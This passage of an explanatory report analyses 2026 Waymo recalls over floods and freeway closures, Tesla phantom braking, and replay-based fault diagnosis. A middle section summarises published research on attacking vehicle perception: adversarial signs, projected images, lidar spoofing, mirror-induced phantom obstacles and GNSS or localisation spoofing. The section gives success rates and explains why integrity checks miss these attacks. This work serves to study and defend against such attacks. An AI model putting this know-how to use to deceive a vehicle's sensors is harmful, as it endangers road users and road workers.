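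Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If the claim is accurate, it is stronger evidence in Austin than elsewhere, because every bus there has a camera and a robotaxi that passes one illegally has a good chance of being caught. In Atlanta, as Koopman notes, reports depend on somebody happening to see the car. Several months of school without a citation in Austin would be real evidence of improvement, though how many trouble-free encounters are needed to show that a fix works is a statistical question. However, the period includes a summer holiday, and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

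By mid-November 2026 NHTSA had not decided whether the remedy was adequate. The NTSB, which opened its investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, had not determined a probable cause for the pass on East Oltorf Street.

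## Flooded roads and closed freeways in 2026: recognising a hazard and responding to it

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the event in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), without naming the city. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), which draws on Reuters, places the event in San Antonio and reports no injuries.

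A Waymo car on East Oltorf Street had set off because a human gave a wrong answer. Waymo mentions no human input or failed component in the flood filing, and it estimates that all the recalled vehicles had the defect.

A car can drive into a flood because its software doesn't detect the water (a failure of recognition) or because it detects the water but selects a bad action (a failure of response). Waymo's description suggests a failure of response. The company wrote that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. A better water detector would have done little to help in such a case, because the car had already detected the water.

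The line between the two failures is less clear than this suggests, because perception software usually deals in degrees of confidence. Cameras and lidar pick up the surface of the water and get little information about the road underneath, so the depth is partly a guess. Suppose the software puts the chance that the water is impassable at p. Let S be the cost of stopping and F the cost of driving into impassable water. Stopping is then the better choice when

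p × F > S, or p > S / F.

If driving in is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever p is above 1 per cent. But stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a fast road, where another driver may run into the back of the car. If that makes S ten times as large, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, and a car that puts the chance at 5 per cent will stop on a slow street and carry on along a fast one. (Hitting deep water at speed is also worse, which pushes the threshold back down.)

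A trade-off like this would explain why Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads, but this is only a guess. Waymo left the "description of the cause" field on the recall form blank, and the filing does not show how the planner weighs stopping against driving into floodwater.

### Keeping cars away from the water

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the incident, and four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. A car that encountered a flood anyway would presumably have responded as before.

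Limiting where and when the cars operate reduces how often they encounter floods. If a hypothetical fleet met ten floods a month and drove into three, cutting the encounters to one a month would reduce the expected failures to 0.3 without any change to the driving software. Waymo could impose such a limit within hours because it controls the maps and decides when the cars operate. New planning software takes longer because engineers have to check that a car that stops more readily for water does not also stop for puddles in fast traffic.

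The weakness of weather limits is that somebody now has to predict the floods. According to SFist (2026), Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas around 21 May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. The April limits covered only higher-speed roads. SFist does not give the type of road that flooded, so the cars may have entered water on slower streets or on faster roads that the weather controls missed.

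In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and required Waymo to amend the filing to describe it.

### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeways to its passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in June, gives the company's account of what went wrong at roadworks that spring.

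In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered scheduled construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May seven cars already on the freeway in the Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. Waymo says the ADS wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

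A planner can get the priority wrong by giving too little weight to a row of cones. When something blocks the lane ahead, it can then rate the closed lane as the safest place to go, because closed lanes are often empty for long stretches. But the filing's "and/or" doesn't show how many of the seven cars had this problem, how many failed to recognise the zone, or whether some did both. Waymo also did not identify the other hazards. As in the flood filing, the field for the cause is blank, and the two explanations come from the description of the defect and the chronology.

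The two failures can also depend on each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner assigns a cost of 8 to staying near a hazard and 5 to entering a closed lane. It enters the lane. Engineers correct the priority by raising the second cost to 20, and the car now stays out. At the next closure, though, the perception software gives only a 30 per cent chance that the lane is closed. The expected cost of entering is then

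0.3 × 20 = 6,

which is less than 8, so the car enters again. With these costs the new priority has an effect only when the car is at least 40 per cent confident that the lane is closed.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential area. It is not clear whether this car was one of the seven in the filing.

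### The June repair

Waymo stopped freeway service after the Bay Area incidents, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. All had the fifth-generation system, because only those vehicles could drive on freeways without a human.

When Waymo first filed, it promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. The amended version of 2 July, also titled NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is more specific. The new software:

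- improved the recognition of freeway construction zones
- gave the zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards
- reduced the car's speed when it detected that it might be in a zone
- improved its response to emergency vehicles in the same circumstances.

Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and gave remote assistance workers more scope to help a car that had entered one.

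The first two changes correspond to the two explanations in the filing. The others limit the harm after a car has made the mistake, and they would also have been useful in the situation Slade described.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle got the update. Presumably the updated cars returned first, but Waymo does not say so in the filing.

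### The autumn incidents

The problem recurred in eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Waymo's November filing, as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November the company made a change intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, dates these three incidents to 9 November.

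The best-known incursion also involved three cars, on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, dates it to 5 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the cars entered on separate occasions. The Burlingame cars may be different from the three on 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong. The total in the filing is 11 either way.

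If three cars entered a closed lane three days after the change of 6 November, the limit on exposure to closed lanes failed quickly. Such a limit requires up-to-date information about where the closures are, and road crews can put out cones at short notice or move them during the night.

On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to drive past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and California Highway Patrol officers held it back. AutoSpies adds that the car briefly used the shoulder. The officers were running the break themselves, and there were no roadworks. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash.

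Waymo has not publicly explained this attempt in detail. The software may have failed to recognise the patrol car's weaving as a command to stay behind, or it may have recognised a slow emergency vehicle and treated it as an obstacle to pass. Video from another car cannot show which happened, because both would produce the same movement.

The June repair probably had little effect on what happened on I-280. According to the July filing, the repair improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and I-280 may have had no cones or signs to suggest one. The cars presumably had other rules for emergency vehicles on open roads, but the recall did not cover those.

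### California's order and the November recalls

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on all the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. The department announced the order on 17 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, and cited the Burlingame and I-280 incidents.

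According to CBS News, the DMV said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The order stays in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, which is a wider range than the incidents that led to the order.

Waymo then went further than California required and suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said it would continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

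Suspending freeway driving completely requires far less foresight than the earlier limits did. Waymo no longer has to predict which lane a crew will close. It only needs to know whether a road is a freeway, which its map already shows. But passengers' trips are slower, and the cars drive more on surface streets, which have hazards of their own.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still in development. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each. An early press report gave 3,871, according to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, but that is the number from the June recall.

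| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | 3,791 | Driving into floods on faster roads | Limits by weather and map from 20 April; final remedy in development in May |
| 26E035 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software installed 16 to 29 June |
| 26E086 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving suspended; software in development |
| 26E087 | 4,488 | Moving off against a hand signal | Software installed by 6 November |

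Most of the same cars appear in all four rows. The difference between the second and third rows does not measure the fleet's growth exactly, because the June recall left out sixth-generation cars. The November total shows that Waymo had more cars than the roughly 3,900 implied by the press estimate made when NHTSA opened its school-bus query.

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the officer was temporarily out of view.

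Here the car recognised the command and responded correctly, but then apparently stopped applying it. A command to wait should still apply once the officer is out of sight. It is unclear from these accounts whether Waymo's software discarded the command, as Uber's discarded Herzberg's tracking history in Tempe, or retained it but gave it too little weight.

### What the spring incidents made predictable

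By the evening of 19 April, engineers could safely predict, even without understanding the cause, that some Waymo cars would drive past closure signs like the ones in Phoenix. Five had done so in one day, and the cars shared a design.

Predicting what a particular car would do at a particular ramp was harder. Waymo's filing gives the number of cars that entered the closures, but not the number that reached them and turned away. If only five cars reached those signs on 19 April and all five drove past, the next car would probably do the same. If 500 reached them and only five drove past, the next car would probably stay out, and the engineers would have to find out what was different about the five.

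Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on just two days, which suggests that the failure rate at certain closures was high. Rare accidents scattered over many miles would be unlikely to cluster like this, but we would expect clustering if a particular arrangement of signs or cones triggered the same weakness in one car after another. If so, the 13 entries gave engineers perhaps only three or four distinct scenes to learn from. Waymo has not published the locations, so this is an inference from the dates.

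The April incidents were less useful for predicting those in May. In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise signs at ramps to planned construction zones, and a database of planned closures is a reasonable response. In the Bay Area the cars were already on the freeway and left an open lane for a closed one. A database might show that a freeway had roadworks that night but not where the cones began or how wide the gaps were.

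By the end of June, a cautious engineer should have expected Waymo's cars to enter construction zones in a third way at some point, though not when or where. Waymo had responded to one kind of entry, and a month later its cars had entered in another way. Traffic breaks were also foreseeable, in that they are a routine police practice in California. Anyone who listed the ways the authorities close a freeway would have included them, and could have tested a car behind a weaving patrol car on a closed track.

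### Why a repair may fail at the next closure

The published accounts of the November filing do not explain why the June software failed to prevent the autumn incidents. The wording Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, covers both recognition and response, so the possible reasons below are inferences.

Road crews build each closure from common parts but rarely build the same one twice. Suppose there are five types of marker, six spacings, four positions for the closed lane, four lighting conditions and five patterns of surrounding traffic. That makes

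5 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 2,400

combinations. A test set built from the spring incidents, with 100 variations, would cover about 4 per cent of them. Engineers do not have to test every combination, because good software generalises from one to the next. But they have to guess which differences matter to it. Cones twice as far apart may look like a minor change to an engineer and still stop the perception software from joining them into a line.

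Testing a repair against known incidents also tends to make it look better than it is. Engineers adjust the software until it handles the recorded scenes, so success on those scenes is weak evidence that it will handle others. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same limitation. A better test would hold back some closures, preferably from a different city, until engineers had finished the repair, and then count how often the car stayed out of them.

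An overly narrow repair is only one possible explanation. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, while the November recall also covers the sixth generation, which has a different set of sensors. A repair that worked on the older cars may not have worked on the newer ones. A later software release could also have weakened the repair, just as the August 2025 release created the school-bus problem. Waymo had also added freeway service in Austin in September, and longer autumn nights mean more closures in the dark.

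It is hard to tell whether the repair helped. The eight incidents in the first part of the November count start on 1 October, more than three months after the cars returned to freeways. If the summer was free of incidents, the software may have worked until something else changed. But 1 October may just be where Waymo's review began, and the press accounts don't give the number of closures the cars encountered and avoided.

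Ordinary diagnostics would not distinguish between these explanations. Investigators would need each car's software version and generation, and its perception output as it approached the cones. If that output showed with high confidence that the lane was closed and the car entered anyway, the response failed; if it showed the lane as open, the car failed to recognise the closure.

### Waymo's position

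Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving. It says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and that its surface-street service, which provides more than half a million trips a week, continues to operate safely.

The company also says the closed-lane incidents in the autumn involved no collisions or injuries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports the same for the spring. This deserves some weight, since a car in the wrong lane still has its ordinary collision avoidance. Hogan criticises Waymo's handling of the traffic break but thinks its cars are good at not hitting things.

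But 24 entries without a collision is a small sample. Even if all 24 were independent, a collision rate of up to about 12 per cent per entry would be compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence. The clustering weakens the evidence further, because several cars passing through the same empty zone on the same night provide little evidence about a zone full of workers. The claim also applies only to the freeway incidents, since the hand-signal recall began with a crash.

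Waymo and the DMV could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A fleet can have a low injury rate overall and still behave badly in a rare situation where a mistake could kill somebody working on foot. At the end of November 2026, the DMV's order was still in force, and Waymo had not announced when its freeway service would return.

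## False objects and deceived sensors

Waymo's cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones. Cars also make the opposite mistake and brake or swerve for something that isn't there. The planner works from a list of objects with positions and speeds, and it responds to a false entry as it would to a true one. The false entry may come from a shadow, a software fault or somebody trying to deceive the sensors, and in each case the car can be running exactly the software its manufacturer released.

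### Phantom braking

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y slowed sharply for no visible reason while adaptive cruise control was on. Drivers call this phantom braking. The features involved only assist a driver, who has to keep watching the road, but a driverless car can make the same mistake.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the report that closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, describes a typical event in which a car travelling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

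Losing 15 mph (6.7 m/s) in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind is about 63 metres back, and the gap shrinks by about 7 metres while the Tesla brakes. A driver only 10 metres behind would have about 3 metres left and would still be closing.

NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries among 695,000 cars. After removing duplicates, it counted about 25,900 complaints, most of them made to Tesla. The report lists 3,547 unique vehicles. If that figure covers the same complaints, about 0.5 per cent of the cars had complaints, averaging seven each.

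NHTSA did not confirm a cause, but it found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch is a plausible explanation, since a shadow can look like an obstacle to a camera but returns no radar echo. However, complaints to the agency also rose and fell with publicity, including the opening of the investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the opening report, listed 354 complaints, while the closing report gives 314 for the same date.

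Tesla released two updates in early 2022 that targeted the unexpected braking. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the case. The updates may well have worked, but owners also get used to a fault or stop reporting it. In closing the case, the agency cited the low demonstrated hazard and said it had not ruled out a defect.

By 2022 anyone could have predicted that some of these cars would brake on a sunny highway with no obstacle ahead, but not which shadow would trigger the braking. Drivers probably helped keep these events harmless by quickly pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi.

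### The Tesla braking recall of 2021

A few months earlier, a real software fault had produced a similar symptom. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes an update the company released late on 23 October 2021 to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" software. When a car woke from one of two standby modes, in which one of its two computer chips was asleep, the chips could lose communication with each other. The neural networks that processed video then ran less consistently and sometimes calculated negative velocities for other vehicles. This led to false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

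A wrong velocity matters because emergency braking depends on the time to collision:

time to collision = gap / closing speed.

Suppose a Tesla is 40 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so they will not collide. A negative velocity presumably meant that the software had calculated that the car ahead was moving backwards. If it calculates a backward speed of 5 m/s, the calculated closing speed becomes 35 m/s and the time to collision 1.1 seconds.

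| | Recall of October 2021 | Phantom-braking investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 11,728 | 695,000 |
| What slowed the car | Emergency braking, with a chime and a message | Driver-assistance features such as cruise control |
| Reports | 39 | About 25,900 |
| Trigger | Waking from standby after the update | None confirmed; many reports mention sun and shadows |
| Outcome | Cause found within a day | Closed after more than four years |

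Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault at will by the evening of 24 October, because a definite sequence of events caused it. They released a correction the next morning. The comparison with NHTSA's investigation is a little unfair, since Tesla knew which update had gone out the night before the reports began. The recalled fault also can't explain many of the later complaints, because every affected car had the corrected software by 12 November.

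The hashes would have matched, as with Waymo's school-bus update, so comparing them could not have distinguished this fault from a shadow. The version number was far more useful because only cars with that release had the fault.

Tesla also switched off emergency braking and collision warnings on affected cars while it worked on the fix. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms*, owners posted on Twitter that nobody had told them and that they found out from their cars' menus. An owner that weekend might have wrongly believed that nobody had overridden the car.

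### Altered signs and projected images

An attacker can also create a false object, or hide a real one, without touching the car. An adversarial sign carries a printed pattern that makes a neural network misread or miss the sign, although people can still read it. Unlike the BadNets attack, which required control of the network's training to plant a trigger, an adversarial sign works on a network that nobody has tampered with.

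*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system and reported that adversarial signs fooled the system consistently in real driving conditions.

A broader test found much weaker effects. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 or 2024 car models from popular brands against three published methods of hiding signs. They drove towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The methods had no effect in any of three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method. In the other two combinations, they hid the stop sign from one model every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original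 papers' tests on unfamiliar networks.

A method that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, because 28 combinations failed in the same way. But the test measured only whether the dashboard displayed the sign, so it doesn't show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. Three of the four models remembered a sign for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and cleared it only when the car passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To plant a false sign, one success is enough. If each of n moments is independent and the attacker succeeds with probability p at each, then

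P(hide) = pⁿ and P(plant) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the attacker hides a real sign about 3 per cent of the time and plants a false one about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars, so the 97 per cent figure is theoretical for commercial vehicles.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation. The one model without memory was still not fooled by any altered stop sign, and the model that missed the stop sign had memory. The low speed may also have made the cars look more robust than they are. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph but less than three seconds at 40 mph, so at the higher speed it has fewer chances to detect the sign.

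Researchers have also used projectors to cast misleading images onto roads, vehicles and buildings, sometimes in short bursts that anomaly detectors miss. Unlike a sticker, a projection leaves nothing behind for an investigator to photograph. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that camera attacks depend on lighting and are hard to sustain when the car and the target are both moving.

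The survey gives another reason to distrust results from a simplified laboratory system. In one experiment, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that small lidar errors made the test system predict that the car would move, and the system braked. Apollo, an open-source driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu, does not predict paths for objects that are barely moving. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same errors would not have caused a false prediction there.

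### False lidar returns

A lidar measures the time t that a laser pulse takes to come back, and calculates the distance as

r = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. This assumes that the pulse is the lidar's own and that it travelled in a straight line. Lidar spoofing, the use of false signals to deceive the sensor, usually breaks the first assumption with another laser.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested lidar spoofing on moving cars. Earlier experiments had reached at most 5 km/h and a range of 15 metres, but Sato and colleagues could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Their attack that hid a real object from the lidar succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance at that speed. They also inserted more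 than 1,000 false points at 60 km/h.

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats the methods that insert an object at a chosen place. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which marks the pulses with a pattern so that the lidar can recognise its own. The researchers could still erase more than 96 per cent of the points in part of a sensor's view when they had partial knowledge of its timing. Ghost objects are therefore mainly a problem for older sensors, but newer ones can still be made to miss real objects.

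The team also tested a whole vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving stack. Inserting and removing objects both affected how it drove, and in the removal test it failed to detect an SUV-sized object and hit a mock parked car. But it was travelling at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The 60 km/h results show the effect on the lidar data, but they do not show that a complete driving stack would crash at that speed.

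A mirror breaks the other assumption, that the pulse travels in a straight line. If a pulse hits a mirror 10 metres away and then a wall 8 metres from the mirror, the lidar records an object 18 metres away, directly behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which flat mirrors created phantom obstacles and concealed real ones. It also reports that, on Autoware, the mirrors disrupted object detection, corrupted the map of occupied space and triggered hazardous driving behaviour. Pulse fingerprinting should not help, because the returning pulse is the lidar's own. A polished shopfront could accidentally cause the same error.

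### False positions

A car may also swerve because it has misjudged its own position. If localisation places the car half a metre left of where it really is, the controller steers half a metre to the right to correct an error that doesn't exist.

Many self-driving cars locate themselves by matching lidar points to a map. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers aimed false laser signals at ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms they tested. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to places with many distinct features, such as city streets, where earlier attempts often failed. Both experiments concerned lidar localisation, which is one part of the driving system. A car that also uses wheel sensors and satellite positioning might correct part of the error.

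A transmitter on the ground can also falsify satellite positions by imitating the satellites' signals. Luna (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, tested the commercial units that vehicles and roadside equipment use to exchange positions. The units accepted invented journeys at steady speeds of 90, 145 and 200 km/h and did not detect the deception. The experiment tested communication equipment, so it does not show how a complete car would steer. Zhang and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a modern driving stack, which combines satellite positions with other measurements.

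### Why hashes and trouble codes stay clean

None of these deceptions changes a stored file, so hashes and attestation reports still match. Message authentication confirms only that the right unit sent the list of lidar points, including the false ones.

A false return can also arrive on time and within the normal range, so it need not set a trouble code. Even erasing a large object from the lidar data may pass a simple check on the total number of points. Sato and colleagues erased points from a window 20 degrees wide, less than 6 per cent of a full circle. If a rotating lidar spreads its points evenly, the total falls by less than 6 per cent, and driving past an open field could change it as much.

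### What could expose the deception

Disagreement between sensors is an obvious clue that one of them is wrong, as when the lidar reports a van and the camera shows an empty lane. Fusing their data makes attacks on a single sensor harder, but Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion. The published success rates may therefore be too high for real cars, and the protection from fusion is poorly measured. Some researchers have built objects that deceive the camera and the lidar at the same time.

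The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors each independently miss 1 per cent of real obstacles and report an obstacle in 1 per cent of empty scenes (invented figures).

| Rule | False braking | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Brake only if both report it | 0.01% | 1.99% |

Neither rule is safe in every scene. A camera may fail to detect a real van in fog, and a car that waits for camera confirmation will hit it.

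Physically impossible behaviour also suggests that a detected object is false. A van cannot jump 20 metres between two lidar scans, and a solid object should block the view of whatever is behind it. But these checks take time. At ten scans a second, a car going 60 km/h travels 5 metres in three scans, and a real child can appear from behind a parked van as suddenly as a false object.

For false positions, Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's result with dead reckoning, which estimates movement from the car's inertial sensors. They report that this detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error. Dead reckoning drifts, however. An accelerometer with a constant error b produces a position error of

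½ × b × t²

after t seconds. With b = 0.01 m/s², the error is half a metre after 10 seconds but 18 metres after a minute. The comparison therefore works well for sudden shifts, and an attacker who moves the position slowly may stay within the expected error.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes how a false satellite track can evade the usual filters entirely if it agrees with the car's real motion and the road network. It proposes comparing manoeuvres as well as coordinates, so that a satellite track showing a left turn would conflict with camera images of a car going straight on. A slow sideways drift would presumably be harder to catch because it involves no distinct manoeuvre.

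A car can use its map to detect a false stop sign, but if it ignored every unmapped sign, it would also ignore the temporary ones that road crews put up. Maps can also be wrong, as in the Cruise crash. Nearby cars could report whether they see the same object, provided the car has a good connection and reason to trust them. This comparison is weaker for satellite positions, because a second car within range of the same false signal may make the same error and appear to confirm the first car's position.

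Investigators have the best chance of finding out what deceived a sensor if the car stored its raw data. A log entry that reads "vehicle, 18 metres" shows what the software concluded, while the camera images and lidar points may reveal that a shadow or mirror caused the detection. But a lidar that records a million points a second at 16 bytes each (round figures) produces about 58 gigabytes an hour, so a car may keep only a short rolling buffer. Raw data also shows only what the sensor received. If a positioning receiver stores just the position it calculated, engineers can't examine the false signal afterwards.

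### Malicious attacks on public roads

Researchers staged all the deceptions described above, and none is a confirmed malicious attack on a public road. Even a complete absence of reports would be weak evidence that no attacks had happened. A driver whose car brakes for a projected image would probably complain of phantom braking, and a workshop would find no trouble code. The car might also have deleted the raw data before anybody asked for it.

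There are still reasons to think such attacks are rare. Laser spoofing of a moving car needed precise aim and specialised equipment, and most of the altered signs failed on commercial cars. Other methods are cheaper, since the mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving* needed no electronics and Luna used inexpensive radio equipment. But somebody who wants to cause a crash at a junction can simply steal the stop sign, which also endangers human drivers. A shadow, a reflection or a software fault is a more likely explanation for a single unexplained stop than an attack.

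Location can help narrow down the cause. If several cars brake at the same spot but drive normally elsewhere, the engineers should visit it at the same time of day and look for anything that could have affected all of them. They may find a mirror, but the sensor data will not show whether somebody put it there to deceive cars or to help drivers see round a corner.

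## Finding the cause from recordings: replay and fault-localisation experiments

When a car behaves oddly and its diagnostics are clean, engineers can replay the recording of the drive with one factor changed and see whether the odd behaviour disappears. This requires a complete recording and software that gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, and both are hard to get. Researchers have also built tools that search recordings and source code for the likely cause. In small trials, these tools have usually pointed to the right part of the software, but they are worse at explaining the failure.

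### One collision and three suspects

In an invented example, a driverless car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits a wheelie bin that has rolled into its lane. The engineers align the logs in time and look for the first point where the car didn't behave as they expected.

The relevant part of a recording can be hard to find. At Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless mining trucks, staff often write the incident report after the truck has stopped, so the reported time can be several minutes late. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to deal with this by searching the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error.

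In the bin case, the logs show three departures:

- Perception listed the bin only when it was 24 metres away, although the camera images show it from 40 metres.
- Prediction expected the bin to roll clear of the lane, but it slowed down and stopped there.
- Control began braking with the bin 5 metres away and requested 8 m/s², but the car achieved only 6, which was within the diagnostics' tolerance.

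Perception went wrong first, and a late detection could have left the other modules too little time. But the earliest error isn't necessarily the one that mattered. The engineers therefore run a counterfactual test for each suspect, correcting one module and leaving the others as they were. The speed at impact is

v = √(10² − 2 × braking × distance).

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Braking starts at 5 m; the car hits the bin at 6.3 m/s |
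| Perception lists the bin from 40 m | The same |
| The car achieves the full 8 m/s² | Braking starts at 5 m; the car hits the bin at 4.5 m/s |
| Prediction expects the bin to stop in the lane | Braking starts at 24 m; the car stops about 16 m short |

The unchanged replay has to come first, because if it does not reproduce the collision, the other rows cannot be used to find the cause. Here it does, and only the change to prediction prevents the collision. The engineers then read the prediction code and find that it exactly follows a rule that rolling objects keep their speed.

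The last row needs a simulator as well as the recording. After one second of braking at 6 m/s², the replayed car would be 3 metres behind its recorded position, so the recorded images would show the road from the wrong place, and engineers would need the simulator to work out what the sensors would have detected. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between experiments on stored data, where the software's actions cannot affect its later inputs, and closed-loop experiments, where they can.

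### A red truck in a roundabout

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) automated much of this process in *ROCAS*, a tool they tested on simulated accidents. In one example, LAV, an open-source driving system, stopped abruptly in a roundabout with no red light. LAV uses a neural network to estimate from camera images the probability that the car should brake, which is normally close to zero without a red light. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2, and LAV brakes at anything above 0.1.

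ROCAS analyses such an event in four steps:

1. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and the other vehicles.
2. It changes the surroundings as little as possible until the accident disappears. Removing the truck is enough, so the truck is the trigger, and the run without it becomes a reference.
3. It compares the messages between modules in the two runs to find the module that departed first.
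4. It puts the truck back and changes that module's settings as little as possible until the accident disappears. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 works, but raising the car's maximum speed doesn't.

The new settings must leave the car's path almost unchanged until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the search could avoid any collision by keeping the car parked.

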